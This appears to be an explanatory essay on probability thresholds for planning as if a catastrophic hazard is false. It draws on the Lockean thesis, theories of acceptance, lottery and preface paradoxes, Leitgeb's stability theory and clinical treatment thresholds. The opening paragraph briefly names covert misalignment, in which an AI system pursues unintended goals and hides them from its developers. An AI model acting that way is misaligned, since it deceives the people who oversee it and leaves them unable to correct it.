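# Probability thresholds for treating catastrophic hypotheses as false when planning

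## Belief, probability and planning as if a hazard is false

A probability threshold for treating a catastrophic hypothesis as false is the probability below which a planner ignores a possible disaster. People often apply such thresholds, usually without stating them. Homebuyers set no money aside for a meteorite strike, and engineers do not design footbridges to carry tanks. Planners face the same choice with hazards ranging from floods to covert misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them. In each case, the planner judges the hazard very improbable and then plans as if it will not happen.

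Philosophers have long studied the step from giving a claim a high probability to believing it. Much of their vocabulary also applies to the similar step of planning as if a hazard is false. The two steps are easy to confuse, but a threshold that is sensible for belief can be far too lax for a plan in which people could die.

### Credence and expected utility

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 0.2 should have a credence of 0.8 in a dry day, since the two have to add up to 1. The expected utility of an act is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, added up:

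EU(A) = Cr(o₁ | A) × U(o₁) + Cr(o₂ | A) × U(o₂) + …

Here Cr(o | A) is the credence that outcome o will follow if one does A, and U(o) is how good or bad that outcome would be. For example, a bookseller at an open-air market has a credence of 0.2 in rain, which would ruin €800 worth of books. An awning that would keep them dry costs €100 to hire. If money measures what she cares about, going without the awning has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−800) + 0.8 × 0 = −160. Hiring it has a utility of −100 whether or not it rains, so she should hire it even though she thinks the day will probably stay dry.

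Real credences are often less precise than 0.2. *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (2022) discusses a case in which a man produces, in turn, a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. No particular number seems right for an onlooker's confidence that the next object will also be toothpaste. Some philosophers would allow a range of values instead, such as 10–80%, but others object that nobody has found a plausible rule for acting on a range. Disasters without a track record tend to resemble this case more than they resemble the weather, and a range of credences can include values both above and below a threshold.

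### The Lockean thesis

Most people go through the day without assigning numbers to anything. They simply believe that the shop is open or that the train has left. Richard Foley, an American philosopher, proposed in 1992 to connect this all-or-nothing belief with credence. In his words, "it is epistemically rational for us to believe a proposition just in case" (that is, exactly when) we can rationally hold a credence that is "sufficiently high to make our attitude towards it one of belief". In symbols, with t for the threshold:

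it is rational to believe p ⇔ it is rational to have Cr(p) > t

Silva reports in *The Lockean Thesis* that philosophers agree on little about the threshold t except that it lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1. They also disagree about whether t is the same in every context or rises when more is at stake.

Foley named the thesis after John Locke because of remarks in Book IV of Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*. Locke treats assent there as a matter of degree, which a reasonable person proportions to the grounds of probability on either side. He names no number at which assent becomes belief, and Foley added the threshold himself. Hawthorne and Bovens (1999), however, write in *The preface, the lottery, and the logic of belief* that Locke himself matched belief with a sufficiently high degree of confidence.

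Silva distinguishes a claim about what belief is from a claim about when belief is rational. According to the Threshold View, believing something is just having a high credence in it; "belief-talk is a simple way of categorizing our degree of confidence", as Foley put it in 1993. The Lockean thesis concerns only rationality. Foley saw that it follows from the Threshold View, but one can accept it and still think that belief is a separate state of mind. Suppose a mushroom picker has a rational credence of 0.99 that a mushroom is edible but cannot bring himself to believe it. The Threshold View, with the threshold t at 0.95, rules this case out, since anyone with that credence already believes. The Lockean thesis alone allows the case and implies that it would be rational for him to believe. Dualists, who hold that belief and credence are different attitudes with different roles, typically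 reject both claims.

The thesis also applies to the belief that a hazard H is false. Credences in H and not-H add up to 1, so a credence in not-H above t means a credence in H below 1 − t. If t is 0.95, it is rational to believe that H is false when one's rational credence in H is below 0.05. A father whose rational credence is 0.97 that the ice on a pond will hold therefore rationally believes that it will hold, but he would still be foolish to let his children walk on it. A threshold for belief therefore does not settle what to plan for. The thesis has other problems, the best known being the lottery paradox, in which one ends up believing of every ticket that it will lose.

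### What planning as if a hazard is false involves

Planning as if a hazard is false is a way of acting, and an observer can often recognise it without asking what the planner believes. Suppose that a county archive leases a riverside building for ten years, and let H be the proposition that the river will flood the ground floor during the lease. If the archivist plans as if H is false, she compares shelving plans only by their cost and convenience on a dry floor. *The Context-Sensitivity of Rationality and Knowledge* (Kim, 2012) starts from the premise that a rational deliberator has to identify all the possibilities that are relevant to a decision. The archivist excludes H before she starts weighing her options. She buys no flood barrier and no insurance, and makes no plan for carrying the boxes out. Nobody at the archive reads the river gauge. Her later plans also assume a dry floor. In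 the third year she moves the oldest charters to the ground floor because it is cool, and in the fifth she lets the contract with a salvage firm lapse.

Making further plans that assume H is false is the easiest of these habits to overlook, and over ten years it may do the most harm. Moving the charters increased the loss a flood would cause, but nobody then reconsidered the archivist's original judgement, made when there was less to lose.

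Giving H a small weight is different from planning as if H is false. Suppose the archivist's credence in H is 0.01 and a flood would do €10 million of damage. A €60,000 barrier would prevent 90% of that damage. Refitting the upper floor and keeping everything there would cost €150,000 and prevent all of it. She can budget in two ways.

| Option | Cost with H treated as false | Expected cost with H at 0.01 |
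|---|---|---|
| No precaution | €0 | €100,000 |
| Flood barrier | €60,000 | €70,000 |
| Upper floor | €150,000 | €150,000 |

If she leaves H out of her planning, precautions have no benefit, so she takes none. When she includes H at its small weight, she buys the barrier but leaves the boxes downstairs. She can therefore take a hazard into account without adopting every safeguard, which answers the common objection that one cannot guard against everything.

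If the archivist's credence is halved to 0.005, the expected cost of doing nothing falls to €50,000. The barrier costs €65,000, so she buys nothing on either budget. The budgets still differ, because only one has a line for floods. If a new housing estate upstream raises her credence to 0.02, she can update that line and find that the barrier is now worth its price. Wheeler (2014), in *Character Matching and the Locke Pocket of Belief*, reports a similar general complaint from the probabilist Richard Jeffrey, who held that the Lockean thesis permits people to throw away good information.

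### Accepting what one does not believe

Philosophers call taking something as true in this way acceptance. Robert Stalnaker, who introduced it as a technical term in 1984, wrote that to accept a proposition is "to ignore, for the moment at least, the possibility that it is false" (quoted in Paglieri, *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*). He counted belief as one kind of acceptance. Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, distinguished the two. He argued that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a proposition in one context and not in another, and that people may reasonably accept things they do not believe and not accept some things they do believe. A planning assumption is a proposition that somebody accepts, in this sense, within one plan.

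One of his examples concerns a man deciding whether he can afford to do a large construction project all at once. Each subcontractor can give him only a range of possible costs. He takes it for granted that each will charge the top of the range, and works out whether he has enough money on that basis. He would reason differently if he were betting on the actual total, with a prize for the closest guess. In another example, a soldier in a war zone writes in a letter one morning that he doubts he will live through the day. He then plans his tour of the battlefield on the assumption that he will be there to carry it out.

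These examples suggest opposite ways to plan for a possible catastrophe. The man with the construction project accepts that the bad outcome will happen, because wrongly expecting it would do less harm than wrongly ruling it out. The soldier accepts that he will survive, even if his credence in surviving is low, because he could not otherwise plan his day. But he relies on that assumption only for some purposes, since he took his possible death into account when he wrote the letter.

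Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* describes belief as an involuntary response to evidence and says that it stays the same from one context to the next. It would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun. Acceptance, however, is a choice. A lawyer who believes her client is guilty can, for professional reasons, take his innocence as a premise in the courtroom and drop it at brunch with her friends. Soter proposes that a person who accepts something against her belief keeps the belief but blocks its usual effects on her reasoning and actions. Similarly, the archivist can keep her credence of 0.01 in a flood but leave it out of the plan. Conversely, the father at the pond believes that the ice will hold but refuses to use this as a premise.

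Paglieri doubts that these cases require a separate attitude. The man with the construction project believes that top prices all round are unlikely but possible, and he badly wants to avoid financial trouble, which is enough to explain what he does. Paglieri explains the soldier's behavior by his sense of duty and his conviction that despair would stop him from doing it. This may well be right as psychology, but it matters little for thresholds, because a planner who leaves out the flood behaves the same under either description. Paglieri's description is still useful, because anyone who explains an omitted hazard by her beliefs and goals has to say how probable she thinks it is and how much she would mind. A planner who says only "we assumed there would be no flood" may never have considered either question.

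A similar idea from probability theory is more exact about when acceptance is safe. *Probabilistic Acceptance* (Kyburg 2013), written in the 1990s, refines Richard Braithwaite's older suggestion that to accept a proposition is to be prepared to act on its truth. Kyburg ties acceptance to a range of circumstances, such as planning a trip by public transport, within which people treat the proposition as true and do not bet on it. The range is needed because, for almost any proposition, one can imagine bizarre circumstances in which nobody would act on it.

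In his example, the ratio of costs to benefits lies between 1:3 and 3:1 for every decision in some class. There is then no practical difference between a probability of 0.75 and a probability of 1, or between 0.25 and 0. Acting against a proposition with a probability of 0.75 means accepting a three-in-four chance of a loss for a one-in-four chance of a gain. This is worthwhile only if the gain is more than three times the loss, which is never true in that class of decisions.

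Under Kyburg's condition, someone who rejects a hypothesis at the 0.01 level may treat it as false only in decisions whose stakes have a ratio between 1:100 and 100:1. The barrier costs €60,000 and would save €9 million in a flood, a ratio of 150:1. At a credence of 0.01, the archivist therefore may not treat H as false when she decides about the barrier. At 0.005 the upper limit rises to about 200:1, so she may. At either credence she may treat H as false when she decides where to put a few cheap reading desks. Catastrophes are awkward on this account because the loss is so large compared with the price of most precautions that an assumption which is safe for many everyday decisions can fail for the one that bears on the disaster.

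When a probability is a range of values, Kyburg compares the lower end of the range with the threshold for acceptance. Planners can therefore treat a hazard as false only if even the highest probability in the hazard's range is low enough.

He also treats acceptance as provisional. New evidence can end it even when the range of circumstances has not changed, and that evidence can be indirect. If a shifty-eyed stranger offers two-to-one odds that a certain bird cannot fly, the offer itself is a sign that something is going on. A planner who accepts that H is false therefore has to keep watching for such signs. Nobody at the archive reads the gauge any more, so its provisional assumption has become permanent.

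### Why people plan this way

Planners still could not give every hazard its own small weight. Kyburg remarks that life is too short to calculate all the degrees of belief. Even an expected utility calculation depends on things that its author treats as practically certain, including the frequencies behind the probabilities. In her more careful budget, the archivist assumed that the building would stand and that the barrier would work as its maker promised. She could put a weight on each of these too, but only by making further assumptions.

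Limited attention is central to Bratman's essay, reprinted in *Faces of Intention* (Bratman 1999). It opens by describing people as agents who have seriously limited resources and need to coordinate with one another and with themselves over time. They make partial plans and fill them in later. An existing plan determines which problems they think about next, and they set aside options that are inconsistent with the plan or with their beliefs. This saves a great deal of thought, and it helps to explain why a hazard, once dropped, tends to stay dropped. A yearly flood drill, for example, solves no problem that the archive's existing plans raise, so nobody proposes one.

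People who plan together have a further reason to accept a shared assumption, and Bratman lists the needs of social cooperation among the pressures towards acceptance. If the archive's architect designs for a flood while its conservator stores boxes for a dry floor, part of the money spent on the design is wasted. A shared assumption lets each rely on the other's work, even if they have quite different credences in H and never settle the difference. But agreeing is convenient however probable H is, and it would be just as convenient for the group to assume that the floor will flood.

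Limited attention and the need to coordinate are reasons to have a threshold, but they don't determine its value. Keefe (2024) argues that, for belief, no credence except 1 stands out from its neighbours, so anyone who sets the threshold at 0.75 has to explain why it is not 0.749. Keefe's answer is that belief is vague and has borderline cases. This helps less with planning, since the archivist must either buy the barrier or go without. She could work out a new threshold for each decision, based on how bad each kind of error would be, or adopt one fixed in advance for all hazards of a certain kind. Either way, someone can ask her where the number came from, and why she should stop planning for a catastrophe at 1 in 100 rather than 1 in a million.

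## The lottery and why high probability alone is not enough

A planner will run into trouble with any threshold, whether 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, if she applies it to enough propositions. Henry Kyburg showed this for belief with an imaginary lottery, which he described in a 1959 lecture and published in 1961.

### A thousand tickets

The lottery has 1,000 tickets, each equally likely to win, and exactly one will. Suppose a woman follows the Lockean thesis with a threshold of 0.99. Her credence that ticket 1 will lose is 0.999, so it is rational for her to believe that it will lose. The same goes for every other ticket.

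Most people follow the conjunction rule without noticing. Under this rule, someone who believes two things may also believe that both are true. From her first two beliefs, she concludes that tickets 1 and 2 will both lose, which has a probability of 0.998. With nine tickets the probability is 0.991. With ten it is 0.99, which is no longer above her threshold, but the rule does not depend on probabilities, so she can keep applying it. She ends up believing that all 1,000 tickets will lose, even though she knows that one will win.

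With a higher threshold, a larger lottery produces the same contradiction. For example, 100,000 tickets are enough at a threshold of 0.9999. She therefore has to give up one of three claims: that high probability is enough for rational belief, that she may conjoin her beliefs, or that rational beliefs never contradict one another.

Many philosophers give up the first and deny that she should believe that any particular ticket will lose. Dorst, in *Lockeans Maximize Expected Accuracy*, lists some of their reasons: perhaps believing something means ruling out the alternative, or takes more than statistical evidence, or aims at knowledge. He replies that people don't talk this way. People who hear there is a 70% chance of rain readily say they think it will rain, and it makes no sense to say that Tim thinks the dog is outside but doesn't believe it. This is decent evidence about the meaning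 of "believe", but it doesn't show which beliefs a planner can rely on.

Refusing to believe anything about single tickets would not remove the difficulty, because David Makinson found a similar one in 1965 without a lottery. An author has checked every claim in her long reference book and believes each of them. She also knows that long books contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that some must remain. Suppose the book makes 1,000 independent claims and her credence in each is 0.995. The chance that all of them are true is then 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. With a threshold of 0.99, she believes every claim in the book and also that at least one is false. Hardly anyone would call her irrational, and her evidence for each claim comes from ordinary checking, not just statistics.

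### Fifty hazards dropped one at a time

The leader of an Antarctic research station is planning for the winter. She has a list of fifty hazards that could kill someone, such as a fire in the generator shed or a fouled water tank. Each has a 1% chance of happening, independently of the rest. Her rule is to treat any hazard below 2% as false, so she drops all fifty.

Although she made no mistake about any single hazard, there is a 39.5% chance that at least one of the 50 hazards will happen, because the chance that none does is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. With 69 such hazards, the chance of at least one would be slightly more than half.

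The chance of at least one hazard occurring depends on how the hazards are connected, which cannot be worked out from their separate probabilities. It would be 1% if a single kind of storm caused all fifty, so that they always came together, and 50% if no two could happen in the same winter.

Her position is worse than that of the author, who can tolerate the tension in her preface because nobody has to act on every claim in the book at once. A plan for the winter relies on all fifty assumptions together. Suppose that a standby aircraft would cost €100,000 and could prevent a loss of €1 million in any one of the fifty emergencies. If she considers only the generator fire, the aircraft would save an expected €10,000, far less than it costs. The same is true of each of the other hazards. If she considers all fifty together, it would save an expected total of about €395,000, even if it could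 fly only one rescue in the winter. She would miss this if she compared the aircraft with one hazard at a time, even if she gave each hazard its own small weight. She has to add up the hazards first, or set a limit for their total and divide it among them, as some safety rules do.

### Giving up the conjunction rule

Kyburg's own answer was to keep the link between high probability and acceptance and drop the conjunction rule. Foley does the same for belief. On their view, a person may believe of each lottery ticket that it will lose, and also believe that one will win, as long as she does not combine these beliefs into a single belief.

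Some logical principles still hold for Lockean belief. Flaminio, Godo and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* that whatever follows from a single proposition is at least as probable as that proposition, so a Lockean who believes the premise also believes the conclusion. With a threshold above 0.5, she also never believes both a proposition and its negation. Problems arise only when she combines several uncertain beliefs, and combining two or three very probable ones is usually safe. Still, her beliefs as a whole can be inconsistent, which Mierzewski (2025) considers a substantial drawback in *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability*.

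One traditional test of whether such an inconsistency is harmful is whether a bookmaker could exploit it with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Rooyakkers (2025), in *Dutch Strategies, Accuracy-Dominance, Lockean Beliefs, and their Plannings*, restates an earlier theorem about this. Suppose someone with threshold t will pay t dollars for a bet that returns $1 if p is true, for any p she believes, and will sell such a bet at the same price for any p she does not believe. The bookmaker can guarantee her a loss only if no assignment of probabilities fits her beliefs at that threshold.

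The believer in the lottery is therefore safe. She buys a thousand bets at 99 cents each, one on each ticket losing, and each pays $1 if she is right. The bets cost $990, and whichever ticket wins, 999 of them pay out and she makes $9. In a lottery with fifty tickets, the bets would cost $49.50 and pay $49, so she would be certain to lose money. But she would not buy them, because the probability that a given ticket will lose is only 0.98, which is below her threshold for believing it. The theorem holds at every threshold, so it gives no reason to prefer one to another.

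Her profit of $9 depends on adding up many small, separate results, so one lost bet hardly matters. The station leader cannot add up her fifty assumptions in this way. If the generator burns down in July, being right about the other forty-nine does not make up for it. Giving up the conjunction rule may well be the right answer for somebody who only has beliefs, but a planner who gives it up still has a single plan that depends on all her assumptions being true together, whether or not she believes that they are.

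### Leitgeb's stability theory

Hannes Leitgeb keeps the conjunction rule and asks for more than high probability. In his stability theory, the conjunction of everything a person believes has to remain probable whatever she might learn, unless what she learns rules it out altogether. Mierzewski gives the exact definition. For a threshold t of at least one half, a proposition X is stable when

Cr(X | E) > t for every E that is consistent with X and has a credence above 0.

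She may then believe X and whatever follows from it, and she can combine these beliefs freely.

"Ticket 1 will lose" is not stable. Suppose she learns that the winner is either ticket 1 or ticket 2. This is consistent with ticket 1 losing, but her credence that it lost drops from 0.999 to one half. The same argument works against any proposition that rules out some tickets but not others, because she could learn that the winner is one of two tickets, only one of which the proposition rules out. So all she can believe about the result is that one of the 1,000 tickets will win.

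However, this verdict depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she distinguishes only between ticket 1 winning and ticket 1 losing, she can no longer learn that "ticket 1 or ticket 2 wins." Nothing she can still learn that is consistent with ticket 1 losing would bring her credence below 0.999, so her belief that it will lose becomes stable.

Hazards behave in the same way. Take a stability threshold of 0.9 and a disaster with a probability of 0.01. If the only possibilities are "disaster" and "no disaster", the station leader may believe that there will be no disaster. But suppose she also divides the safe outcomes by the week in which the relief ship arrives, with twelve weeks equally likely. Each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.0825. If she learned that either there was a disaster or the ship came safely in week three, her credence in safety would drop to about 0.89,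 so she may no longer believe that there will be no disaster. The timetable of the ship has nothing to do with the danger. (Dividing up the hazard instead of the safe outcomes creates a separate problem for fixed cut-offs.)

Goodman and Salow (2023), in *Belief Revision from Probability*, accept that all belief is relative to a question, meaning a way of dividing up the possibilities. Before 100 flips of a fair coin, someone who is asked how many heads there will be can believe that there won't be more than 90. If the question is about the exact sequence of heads and tails, every answer is equally likely, and she can believe nothing about the outcome that she was not already certain of. They suggest that the relevant question is usually the one people are discussing. That seems reasonable for talk about belief, but in planning it would mean that whoever lists the possibilities also decides,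 perhaps unintentionally, which hazards the plan leaves out.

Goodman and Salow also reject stability itself. Suppose someone will flip a fair coin until it lands heads. The chance of heads within seven flips is 127/128, which is over 0.99, so with a threshold of 0.99 they would say one should believe that heads will come by the seventh flip. Yet this belief is not stable, because after six tails the chance of heads on the seventh flip is one half. They see nothing wrong with holding the belief now and changing it as the tails come in. After the first tail, for example, one should expect heads by the eighth flip instead. Planners can do much the same by deciding in advance which news would reopen a question. Rooyakkers argues for a rule of this kind on grounds of accuracy: a person should plan to believe, after learning E, exactly those things that now have a high enough probability given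 E.

Stability is also hard to achieve when there are many possibilities. In *From Probabilities to Categorical Beliefs*, Douven and Rott randomly generated probability distributions over 1,000 possibilities, ten million to test Leitgeb's theory and one million to test the Lockean thesis. They counted how often each theory would let a person believe anything she was not certain of. Leitgeb's theory allowed this in about 12% of cases with a threshold of 0.9 and about 1% with 0.99, while the Lockean thesis allowed it practically every time. When Leitgeb's theory did allow an uncertain belief, the person could usually rule out only the least likely possibility. People's real credences are not random draws, and a planner may put most of her probability on a handful of outcomes, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often she would be unable to rule anything out. They do suggest that a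 planner facing many possibilities of fairly similar probability would get almost no planning assumptions from Leitgeb's theory.

Some decisions may need a demanding standard. Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, draws on Leitgeb's theory for criminal trials and argues that a court should find a defendant guilty if and only if it is rational to believe the defendant is guilty. A court that is not convinced can acquit, but the station leader has no similar default, since she has to spend the winter under some plan.

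### When high-probability beliefs are consistent

The contradiction arises only for some thresholds and sets of credences. Flaminio and colleagues prove exactly when Lockean beliefs are closed under logic, meaning that a person also believes everything that follows from her beliefs taken together. In their version, a person believes a claim when her credence in it is at least the threshold. Her beliefs are closed when every possibility she leaves open is more probable than all the possibilities she rules out combined. With 1,000 equally likely tickets, this requires a threshold above 0.999, so she believes only what she is certain of.

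When the probabilities are unequal, a threshold below 1 can satisfy the conjunction rule, which says that someone who believes two claims should also believe their conjunction. The paper gives an example with four possibilities, which could be the ways a crate might reach a museum: by road (0.6), by rail (0.3), by ship (0.05) or by air (0.05). At a threshold of 0.9, the museum's registrar believes that the crate will come by road or rail, and he can also believe anything that follows from that. At 0.95, he believes that it won't come by ship and also that it won't come by air, but he doesn't believe that it will come by neither, because that has a probability of only 0.9. A stricter threshold can therefore break the conjunction rule when a laxer one satisfies it. Which thresholds work depends on his credences, and he can't tell in advance that 0.95 is safer than 0.9. Leitgeb's later work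 has a similar consequence. As Mierzewski explains, a person often has several stable propositions to choose from, and choosing one as her strongest belief amounts to choosing a Lockean threshold.

The station leader can pass this test too if she lowers her threshold for belief to 0.6. The possibility that nothing goes wrong has a probability of 60.5%, which is more than all the others combined. She can then believe that nothing will go wrong, and all her beliefs about the fifty hazards will be consistent and closed under logic. With a stability threshold of one half, the belief is also stable in Leitgeb's sense. Yet there is still a 39.5% chance of a deadly accident. Consistency is worth having, but a planner can achieve it with a threshold that is too low for safety.

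### Scoring beliefs for accuracy

Another argument tries to derive the threshold from what beliefs are for. If the aim is to believe truths and avoid falsehoods, one can score beliefs like answers in an exam. Let a true belief earn R points and a false one lose W points, with no points either way for having no belief. The expected score for believing p is

Cr(p) × R − (1 − Cr(p)) × W

This is at least zero, and so at least as good as having no belief, exactly when

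Cr(p) ≥ W / (R + W)

With R = 1 and W = 4, a person should believe p when their credence in it is at least 0.8. Kenny Easwaran proved the general result, and Dorst used it to argue that the Lockean thesis follows from the aim of accuracy alone. In the basic version, the score for a set of beliefs is the sum of the scores for the individual beliefs.

The argument also accounts for the inconsistency in the lottery. Let R = 1 and W = 99, which gives a threshold of 0.99. Someone who believes of each of the 1,000 tickets that it will lose is right 999 times and wrong once, so she scores 900 whichever ticket wins. If she had no beliefs about single tickets, she would score nothing. On this way of counting, she does much better by contradicting herself.

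It is much less clear that the argument justifies any particular threshold, because the values of R and W need their own justification. Dorst gives a reason why W should be larger than R. If it were smaller, a person could believe both that a fair coin will land heads and that it will land tails, and gain more from the true belief than they lose from the false one. This keeps the threshold above one half when the same R and W apply to every proposition, but it doesn't determine how far above. A threshold of 0.99 requires a false belief to be 99 times as bad as a true one is good, and dismissing only hazards with a probability below one in a million requires a ratio of 999,999 to 1. Anyone who could defend these ratios could defend the thresholds just as easily. The derivation moves the arbitrary choice into R and W, although people who use it must at least state how much worse they think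 error is than ignorance.

Some philosophers have tried to derive the threshold on general grounds. Douven and Rott report an argument by Alexander Pruss that implies a W of about 2.6 times R, and so a threshold of about 0.72. They also mention Ted Shear and Branden Fitelson, who argue for at least 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio. If a person believes both p and q at threshold t, her credence in not-q is at most 1 − t, and after learning p it can be at most (1 − t)/t. Above 0.618 this is always less than t, so she never switches from believing q to believing not-q just because she has learned something she already believed. Kyburg assumed 0.9 and Foley suggested 0.99. These figures differ widely, and the arguments for the lower ones concern good habits of belief and don't cover what would happen if a belief turned out false.

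Dorst thinks R and W change with the question someone is trying to answer, so he does not want one fixed threshold. Suppose Steve holds 480 of the 1,000 tickets in a lottery and 520 other people hold one each. If asked who will win, most of us would say we think Steve will, even though his chance is only 0.48. On Dorst's account, having to give an answer reduces the penalty for a wrong one enough to bring the threshold below 0.48. If asked whether Steve will win or lose, we would say he'll lose. Dorst therefore treats our beliefs as our best guesses to the question at hand. That may be a good account of how people talk, but the station leader should not start or stop preparing for a fire because somebody phrased the question differently.

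He grants that believing p in this sense does not entitle anyone to rule out not-p, to use p as a premise or to act as if p were true. He thinks only certainty does that. His threshold is therefore for a different attitude from the one a planner takes when she leaves a hazard out of her plan.

Accuracy also seems to be the wrong aim for her. Suppose she gives a credence of 0.99 both to the claim that the generator shed will not burn down this winter and to the claim that the film projector will not break. If only accuracy matters and neither question interests her more than the other, she should believe both claims or neither, because the two possible errors are equally bad. But being wrong about the projector would spoil an evening, while being wrong about the shed could kill the crew. She could raise W for the shed to reflect this. W would then measure the harm done by relying on a false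 assumption, and to set it she would have to work out that harm and what it would take to prevent it.

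## A suspected blood clot and a threshold derived from the costs of error

Doctors face the station leader's problem whenever a patient might have a deadly disease, and since the 1970s they have had a standard way to turn the harms of treating and of not treating into a threshold. Suppose a 38-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in. He has probably strained a muscle, but he might have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in a lung artery. Kline, Courtney and colleagues (2008), in *Prospective multicenter evaluation of the pulmonary embolism rule-out criteria*, report that an embolism's effects range from vague discomfort to sudden death and that at least a quarter of outpatients with one have no obvious risk factor. The doctor could give him an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing but can also cause severe bleeding.

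### The break-even probability

Suppose for now that the doctor has no test and must either treat the man or send him home. Let p be her credence that he has an embolism. B is the benefit of treating a patient who has one, meaning how much better he does with the drug than without it. C is the harm of treating a patient who does not have one. Treatment has the higher expected utility when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

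which rearranges to

p > C / (B + C)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. When p is exactly that high, treating him and sending him home have equal expected utility.

B and C have to be in the same unit. Suppose, for illustration, that treating 1,000 patients with an embolism would save 190 lives, and that treating 1,000 patients without one would kill 10. The break-even probability is then 10/(190 + 10), or 5%. Among 1,000 patients at exactly 5%, treatment would save 9.5 of the 50 who have an embolism and kill 9.5 of the 950 who do not. If the doctor's credence that the man has a clot is 10%, she should treat him even though she thinks he probably doesn't have one.

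The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to C. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* points out that a threshold of 5% means leaving the disease untreated is 19 times as bad as treating somebody needlessly. The ratio varies greatly between diseases. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung, because the treatment is so toxic.

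B is easy to overstate because treatment seldom undoes all the harm of a disease. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives an example in which a missed cancer has a cost of 95, a treated cancer 15, and a needless intervention 5. B is therefore 95 − 15 = 80 rather than 95, and the threshold is 5/85, or about 6%.

The same formula applies to the archivist's flood barrier. C is the barrier's price, €60,000, and B is the €9 million it saves in a flood minus that price, so the break-even probability is 0.67%. The formula applies only to decisions, not to beliefs, and it gives no usable threshold if the possible loss is unlimited.

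### Testing before deciding

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this calculation in 1975 for cases in which the doctor has no further test. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (1980), they added the option of testing first. This requires three more symbols:

- Se, the sensitivity of the test, is the proportion of patients with an embolism who test positive.
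- Sp, its specificity, is the proportion of patients without an embolism who test negative.
- T is the average harm that the test itself does to each person who has it.

The doctor will treat the patient if the test is positive and send him home if it is negative. Compared with sending him home untested, testing changes expected utility by

p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × C − T

The first term is the benefit of finding clots, and the second is the harm of treating people after a false alarm. Setting the whole expression to zero gives the lower threshold:

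p(lower) = [(1 − Sp) × C + T] / [(1 − Sp) × C + Se × B]

The upper threshold comes from comparing testing with immediate treatment. Testing spares most healthy patients the drug, but it misses some clots and does a little harm to everybody. The two options are equally good at

p(upper) = [Sp × C − T] / [Sp × C + (1 − Se) × B]

Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, she should treat without testing. Between the two, she should test and act on the result. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives equivalent formulas and includes the price of the test in T.

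Suppose she can order a scan with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.9, which kills one patient in 1,000. With B = 190, C = 10 and T = 1, all in deaths per 1,000 patients, the thresholds are

p(lower) = (0.1 × 10 + 1) / (0.1 × 10 + 0.95 × 190) = 2 / 181.5 ≈ 1.1%

p(upper) = (0.9 × 10 − 1) / (0.9 × 10 + 0.05 × 190) = 8 / 18.5 ≈ 43%

If her credence is only 0.5%, she should therefore send the man home without a scan. Among 1,000 patients like him, five have an embolism. Scanning everyone would find nearly all of these, and treating them would save 0.9 lives on average. But it would also give about 100 false alarms, and treating those people would kill one of them. The scans themselves would kill another patient. Scanning would therefore kill two people and save fewer than one, so she treats the hypothesis that he has an embolism as false, even though her credence in it is not zero.

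A safer or cheaper test lowers the lower threshold and raises the upper one, so more patients should have it.

| Deaths caused by the scan, per 1,000 patients | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 49% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 43% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 22% |

The lower threshold would be above zero even if the scan were harmless, because the scan would still give false alarms. If the scan killed slightly more than eight patients in 1,000, the two thresholds would meet at 5% and nobody should be scanned.

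Testing is most valuable when the choice between treating and not treating is closest. At a credence of 5%, treating everybody saves no more lives on balance than treating nobody. Scanning 1,000 such patients first would save about seven lives, net of deaths from the scan and from false alarms. A test is worthless if no result would change the treatment. A book from the National Academies Press mentions an exercise test after which the probability of disease is 0.98 if the result is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. A doctor who would treat at 0.76 has no reason to order this test, because they would treat the patient after either result.

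The upper threshold can be much higher than the break-even probability for treatment. *Diagnosis and management of pulmonary embolism* suggests giving anticoagulants once the probability of an embolism reaches 85%. If 85% were the break-even point for a doctor who had no test, needless treatment would have to do nearly six times as much harm as necessary treatment does good, which is hard to believe of a disease that can kill. The figure makes more sense as the point at which to stop testing and treat. With a perfectly accurate scan that killed one patient in 1,000, the upper threshold in the example would be 90%.

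Each precaution has its own probability threshold. Telling the man to come back at once if he starts coughing up blood takes almost no effort, so it is worth doing at a much lower probability of a clot than a scan is.

### The PERC rule

The search for an embolism often begins with a D-dimer test, which measures fragments that clots release into the blood as they break up. The test is almost harmless, but *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism* (Freund, Rousseau and colleagues, 2015) puts its specificity at only 40–60%. A positive result normally leads to a CT scan, whose dye can damage the kidneys and whose radiation slightly raises the risk of cancer. Most of the harm of a D-dimer test therefore comes from what doctors do after a false positive.

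In *Clinical criteria to prevent unnecessary diagnostic testing in emergency department patients* (2004), the American emergency physician Jeffrey Kline and his colleagues used Pauker and Kassirer's method to estimate that doctors should not order the test when the probability of an embolism is below 1.8%. This threshold implies that the benefit of testing a patient who has an embolism is about 55 times the harm of testing one who doesn't.

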